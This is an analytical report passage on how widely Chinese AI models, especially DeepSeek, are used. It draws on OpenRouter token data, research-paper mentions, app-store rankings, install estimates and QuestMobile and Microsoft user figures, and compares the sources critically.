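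Free access can raise token counts faster than any discount. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, out of a chart of programming requests because it had given away a lot of its usage for a time. Free access probably also explains at least part of Xiaomi's sudden rise. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, an undated page from 2026, lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in second place and labels it free. Without Xiaomi, the Chinese share of open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's January 2026 figures would still be about 62%, down from 72.7%.

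American companies also offer models for free. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was one of the three American models in the sum for November 16 to 22, and OpenRouter lists it as free. Use can also rise and fall within weeks. Tencent's Hy4 flash reached second place two weeks after its release, then lost 65% of its tokens in one week. The rankings don't include a reason for the drop.

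### Models used in research papers

Scientists who run experiments with a language model normally name it in the paper. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million papers, up to June 2026, for the names of models. Because "Gemini" may be a constellation and a paper may mention Qwen only as background, Dunivin trained three small language models to sort the passages. The first checked that an ambiguous name referred to the AI model. The second decided whether the authors had used the model, which included testing or fine-tuning it, or had only mentioned it. The third removed authors' disclosures of help from a chatbot, mostly with writing. The second model's decisions agreed with the training labels 89% of the time. About half of the 339,787 papers that contained a model's name passed all the checks.

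Dunivin then separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. Papers that use several often compare models, so researchers include every well-known family regardless of which they prefer. Papers that use a single family are better evidence of preference because the researchers had to choose one.

| Model family | Share of one-family papers, January–June 2026 | Share of papers with several families |
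|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

GPT's lead has shrunk a great deal since 2023, when its share of one-family papers was 80.9%. Qwen appears in seven times as many of these papers as DeepSeek. This is close to Qwen's lead in downloads, though DeepSeek is ahead of Qwen on OpenRouter. Model size is again the most likely reason, since a university group can fine-tune a small Qwen model on its own hardware. Researchers who compare models include DeepSeek fairly often, but few use it alone.

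Researchers at Chinese institutions are much more likely to use Chinese open models. Dunivin looked at the first and last authors of papers that used one model family, adjusting for research field and publication date. In 2026, the estimated probability of using a Chinese open model was 37.1% for papers with an author at a Chinese institution, 15.4% for papers whose authors had Chinese names but worked elsewhere, and 9.2% for papers with no observed link to China. A general preference for open models does not explain the gap, because authors at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than those with no link to choose a non-Chinese open model (15.0% against 18.5%).

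Growth in research use has therefore been strongest inside China, but use has also grown elsewhere. The figure for papers with no link to China rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2%. Papers from Chinese institutions account for 44% of the rise in use of open models from all countries since 2023, and papers with no link to China account for about 40%.

These estimates probably understate China's role. Dunivin could find the country of a first or last author for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, compared with 82% of all papers that used a single closed model family. The missing data is concentrated in recent papers by authors with Chinese names, many of whom may well work in China.

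## App-store rankings and user counts

Most people use AI through an app or a website, and neither download counts nor OpenRouter's data cover that use. DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's US store six days after R1 came out, but its monthly users in China have since fallen by about a third. Doubao, a chatbot app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, now has more than three times as many.

### First place in January 2025

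DeepSeek released the app on January 10, 2025, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), which cites the research firm Sensor Tower. The app ran on the company's V3 model because R1 did not come out until ten days later. Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* reports that it became the top free app in Apple's US store on January 26, up from 31st a couple of days before. The next day it led Apple's Chinese store too. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Tops the Free App Charts in Both the US and China* describes it as the only Chinese app ever to lead both stores at once.

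On January 27, DeepSeek's app was among the top ten free apps in Apple's App Store in 111 countries, but on Google Play in only 18. *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*, a Bloomberg story in Gulf News from soon afterwards, ranks it first "across 140 markets", which could mean in each market or in all of them combined. The app kept its US lead for at least a week, according to GuruFocus' *DeepSeek AI Tops App Downloads, Surpasses ChatGPT but Faces Global Scrutiny* (2025).

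A chart position mainly reflects how fast people are installing an app compared with other apps, along with factors that Apple does not disclose. This favours new apps. ChatGPT had far more users than DeepSeek that week, but many people who wanted its app already had it. An app also does not lose its place when people try it once and never open it again.

### Install estimates

Research firms don't have access to Apple's or Google's own install counts, so they estimate installs from these rankings and other data, including real figures that some developers share with them.

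On January 24, Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated just over a million installs, 60% of them from Apple's store. By the morning of January 27, its estimate had reached 2.6 million. India had the largest share of installs in the first weeks, 15.6%, according to Appfigures data reported by Gulf News. Sensor Tower found that over 80% of installs up to January 27 had come in the previous seven days, starting the day DeepSeek released R1. This is good evidence that R1 and the news about it brought people to the app, which had drawn little interest in its first ten days.

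Sensor Tower also estimated that DeepSeek had 16 million installs in its first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's app over the same period after its launch. But the eighteenth day was January 27 or 28, when Appfigures put DeepSeek's total at 2.6 million. The two firms' methods probably give very different results, since both totals could be right only if people had installed the app more than 13 million times in a day or two. Either total is therefore probably only a rough guide. The comparison with ChatGPT is more reliable because both numbers come from one firm, but the launches differed. ChatGPT's app was at first available only on iPhones in the United States, months after its website had become popular, while DeepSeek's was soon available almost everywhere.

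Both firms' figures leave out most of China, because Google Play does not operate there and Android users get their apps from stores run by Chinese companies. *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* notes that Sensor Tower collects no data from those stores. Sensor Tower still ranked DeepSeek as the third most downloaded AI app of 2025, behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm, put DeepSeek's installs in China alone at an average of 22.6 million a month in the second quarter of 2025, down 72% from the first quarter, according to Tech Edition (2025). That implies about 81 million a month in the first quarter.

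DeepSeek reported having a million users, as distinct from installs, after 14 days and 10 million after 20, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*. ChatGPT had taken 5 days to reach a million and 40 to reach 10 million. By February DeepSeek had the second-most monthly active users of any AI app on phones, with 15% as many as ChatGPT. Its users opened it slightly more often, and for slightly longer, than Perplexity and Claude users opened those apps, so not everyone had installed it just out of curiosity.

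### Monthly users in China

The table gives QuestMobile's estimates of monthly active users in China, in millions. A monthly active user is someone who opens an app at least once in a month. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that QuestMobile published with the next figure.

| Period | DeepSeek | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | about 187 | not given | not given |
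| Second quarter of 2025 | 170 | not given | not given |
| July 2025 | about 149 | about 147 | not given |
| August 2025 | 143 | 157 | not given |
| March 2026 | 127 | 345 | 166 |
| May 2026 | 130 | 382 | 167 |
| September 2026 | 123 | 419 | 158 |

DeepSeek's use in China peaked in the first quarter of 2025. In March it still had more users than the assistants that Huawei and OPPO build into their phones, according to 新浪网's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026). Installs are a poor measure of use. In the next quarter, new installs fell by 72%, but monthly users fell by only 9%, because most people who had installed the app during the excitement over R1 kept opening it.

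Doubao passed DeepSeek in the summer of 2025. KrASIA's *ByteDance's Doubao widens lead over DeepSeek* reports that Doubao had 157 million users in August, up 6.6% from July, while DeepSeek had 143 million, down 4%. These percentages imply that the two apps were almost level in July, with DeepSeek perhaps slightly ahead, although KrASIA says Doubao "remained" first and Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* also treats its lead as an old one. According to KrASIA, many people switched to Doubao, which had added features such as live video calls.

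The gap then widened quickly. By December 2025 Doubao had 155 million weekly users, nearly twice DeepSeek's total, according to KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025). The table omits this figure because weekly counts run lower than monthly ones. The table's March 2026 figures come from 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), and its May figures come from TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). With 382 million users, Doubao was the 16th most used app of any kind in China, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

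*QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) reports 546 million users across all standalone AI apps in September 2026, up 82.1% in a year. The total a year earlier was therefore about 300 million. DeepSeek's app reached nearly half of standalone AI app users in the late summer of 2025 but less than a quarter in September 2026. Most of this decline came from market growth, since DeepSeek's own user count fell by only 14% between August 2025 and September 2026.

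### How much people use each app

Someone who opens an app once a month adds as much to its monthly user count as someone who opens it every hour, and companies can pay to attract occasional users. Alibaba's Qwen app is the clearest case. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) uses data from another research firm, Xsignal, which puts it at 72 million monthly users in January 2026 and 322 million in February, when Chinese companies were giving away cash over the Spring Festival to attract users. After the promotion, its count fell to between 170 and 190 million. Tencent spent a billion yuan on a similar campaign for its Yuanbao app, which by June had lost almost 40% of its February users.

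DeepSeek does much better on use per person. In September 2026 its users opened the app about 65 times on average and spent 136.7 minutes in it, the longest time of any app in QuestMobile's comparison, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Doubao's users averaged 72 opens and 132.5 minutes. Moonshot AI's Kimi averaged 26.2 opens, and Qwen fewer than 20.

DeepSeek had fewer users than Qwen that month, but they opened the app more times in total. Multiplying users by uses per user gives about 8 billion opens for DeepSeek's 123 million users, fewer than 3.2 billion for Qwen's 158 million, and about 30 billion for Doubao. Daily figures also suggest that many of Qwen's users open it only occasionally. According to 杨's account of the QuestMobile report, Qwen had 29 million daily users at the end of September, or 18% of its monthly total, while Doubao had 181 million, or 43%.

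Kimi is much smaller, with between 10 million and 100 million monthly users in June 2026, according to Xsignal. Moonshot AI limited some of its consumer services in July because it was short of computing power and wanted to serve paying customers first. Its app figures therefore partly reflect how much use the company could support.

### Whether V4 brought users back

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, on April 24, 2026. In Xsignal's data, the app's monthly total reached its half-year high in April, then returned to about 160 million in May and June. These totals are higher than QuestMobile's, and the two series should not be mixed, but both move in the same direction. In QuestMobile's data, DeepSeek gained 3 million users, about 2%, between March and May and lost 7 million by September.

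V4 was available for only the last week of April, so if it had won back many former users, May should have been the stronger month. The release probably drew a short burst of attention, much smaller than R1's, from people who soon left again.

Between June and September, DeepSeek's average uses per person rose 5.8% and average time per person rose 9.5%, while both fell for Doubao. If DeepSeek had about as many users in June as in May, total uses were roughly flat over the summer and total time rose by about 4%, even though the app was losing users. V4 may have contributed to the rise in use per person, but so may the departure of people who rarely opened the app, which raises the average without anyone changing their habits.

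### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, gives the most detailed estimates of DeepSeek's use outside China. It puts DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Use was low in North America and Europe and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

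A high share of a country's AI use may still mean few people. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (ClickOrlando, 2026) notes that overall AI use is low in Belarus and Cuba. DeepSeek had only a small share of the American market, but the United States still supplied 9% of its traffic in a16z's ranking from early 2025, and India supplied 8%.

Microsoft measures AI use from telemetry, the anonymous usage data that its software sends back. It adjusts the measurements for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. These adjustments help estimate how many people use AI at all, but they are less able to correct for people preferring one chatbot on a computer and another on a phone, where Microsoft's software seldom runs.

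Microsoft's figure of 89% for DeepSeek's share in China looks wrong. Doubao had overtaken DeepSeek by August 2025 and had 172 million monthly users in September, according to Parameter, so DeepSeek cannot have had 89% of the market in any ordinary sense. Even if the share means the proportion of AI users who used DeepSeek at all, it would be about half among users of standalone apps, based on QuestMobile's numbers. Microsoft may be measuring mostly computers, or comparing DeepSeek mainly with foreign chatbots. Its estimates for Belarus, Cuba and Russia are less prone to this error because Doubao is not a major rival there, but they also depend on how well computer use represents phone use.

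Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, also doubts the African estimate. He argues in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that there is no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek is pulling ahead in Africa, though he agrees that cheap open models appeal to African users who can't afford the alternatives.

Limited access to American services is the best supported of Microsoft's explanations for the pattern. DeepSeek does well in Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Iran, where American companies restrict their services or people have trouble getting foreign technology. Price explains less, because DeepSeek's chatbot is free everywhere, including in countries where hardly anyone uses it, and ChatGPT has a free version too. A free service probably matters most where incomes are low and few people have a credit card to pay for an upgrade.

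An Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek was often more common where it was the default chatbot on widely sold phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. This correlation doesn't establish that preinstallation caused the higher use. Default settings usually affect what people use, but Chinese phones also sell well in poorer countries and in countries under American sanctions, where DeepSeek would have an advantage anyway. Separating the causes would require comparing owners of different phones within the same country, which Microsoft's national averages don't allow.

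South Korea was among the countries that banned or restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, and DeepSeek's share there was minimal later that year. Microsoft attributes the low share to strong alternatives, and South Korea became ChatGPT's second-largest market for paid subscriptions. The restrictions may also have reduced use, but a single figure from after they took effect is not enough to tell by how much.

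These country shares are also a year old. Microsoft's next edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), updates its estimates of overall AI use but not DeepSeek's share.

### Using DeepSeek's models without its app

DeepSeek's app can lose users even as use of its models grows, because people also use the models through other companies' products, such as a bank's app or a phone's built-in assistant.

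According to 杨, AI features inside other apps had 639 million monthly users in China in September 2026, and AI supplied by phone makers had 783 million, compared with 546 million for standalone AI apps. Many people belong to more than one group. QuestMobile's totals do not separate users by model, so DeepSeek's share of these users is unknown.

Developers' use of DeepSeek has risen while use of its app has fallen. DeepSeek ranked first on OpenRouter by a wide margin in late 2026, weeks after QuestMobile recorded the app's lowest user count in the table.
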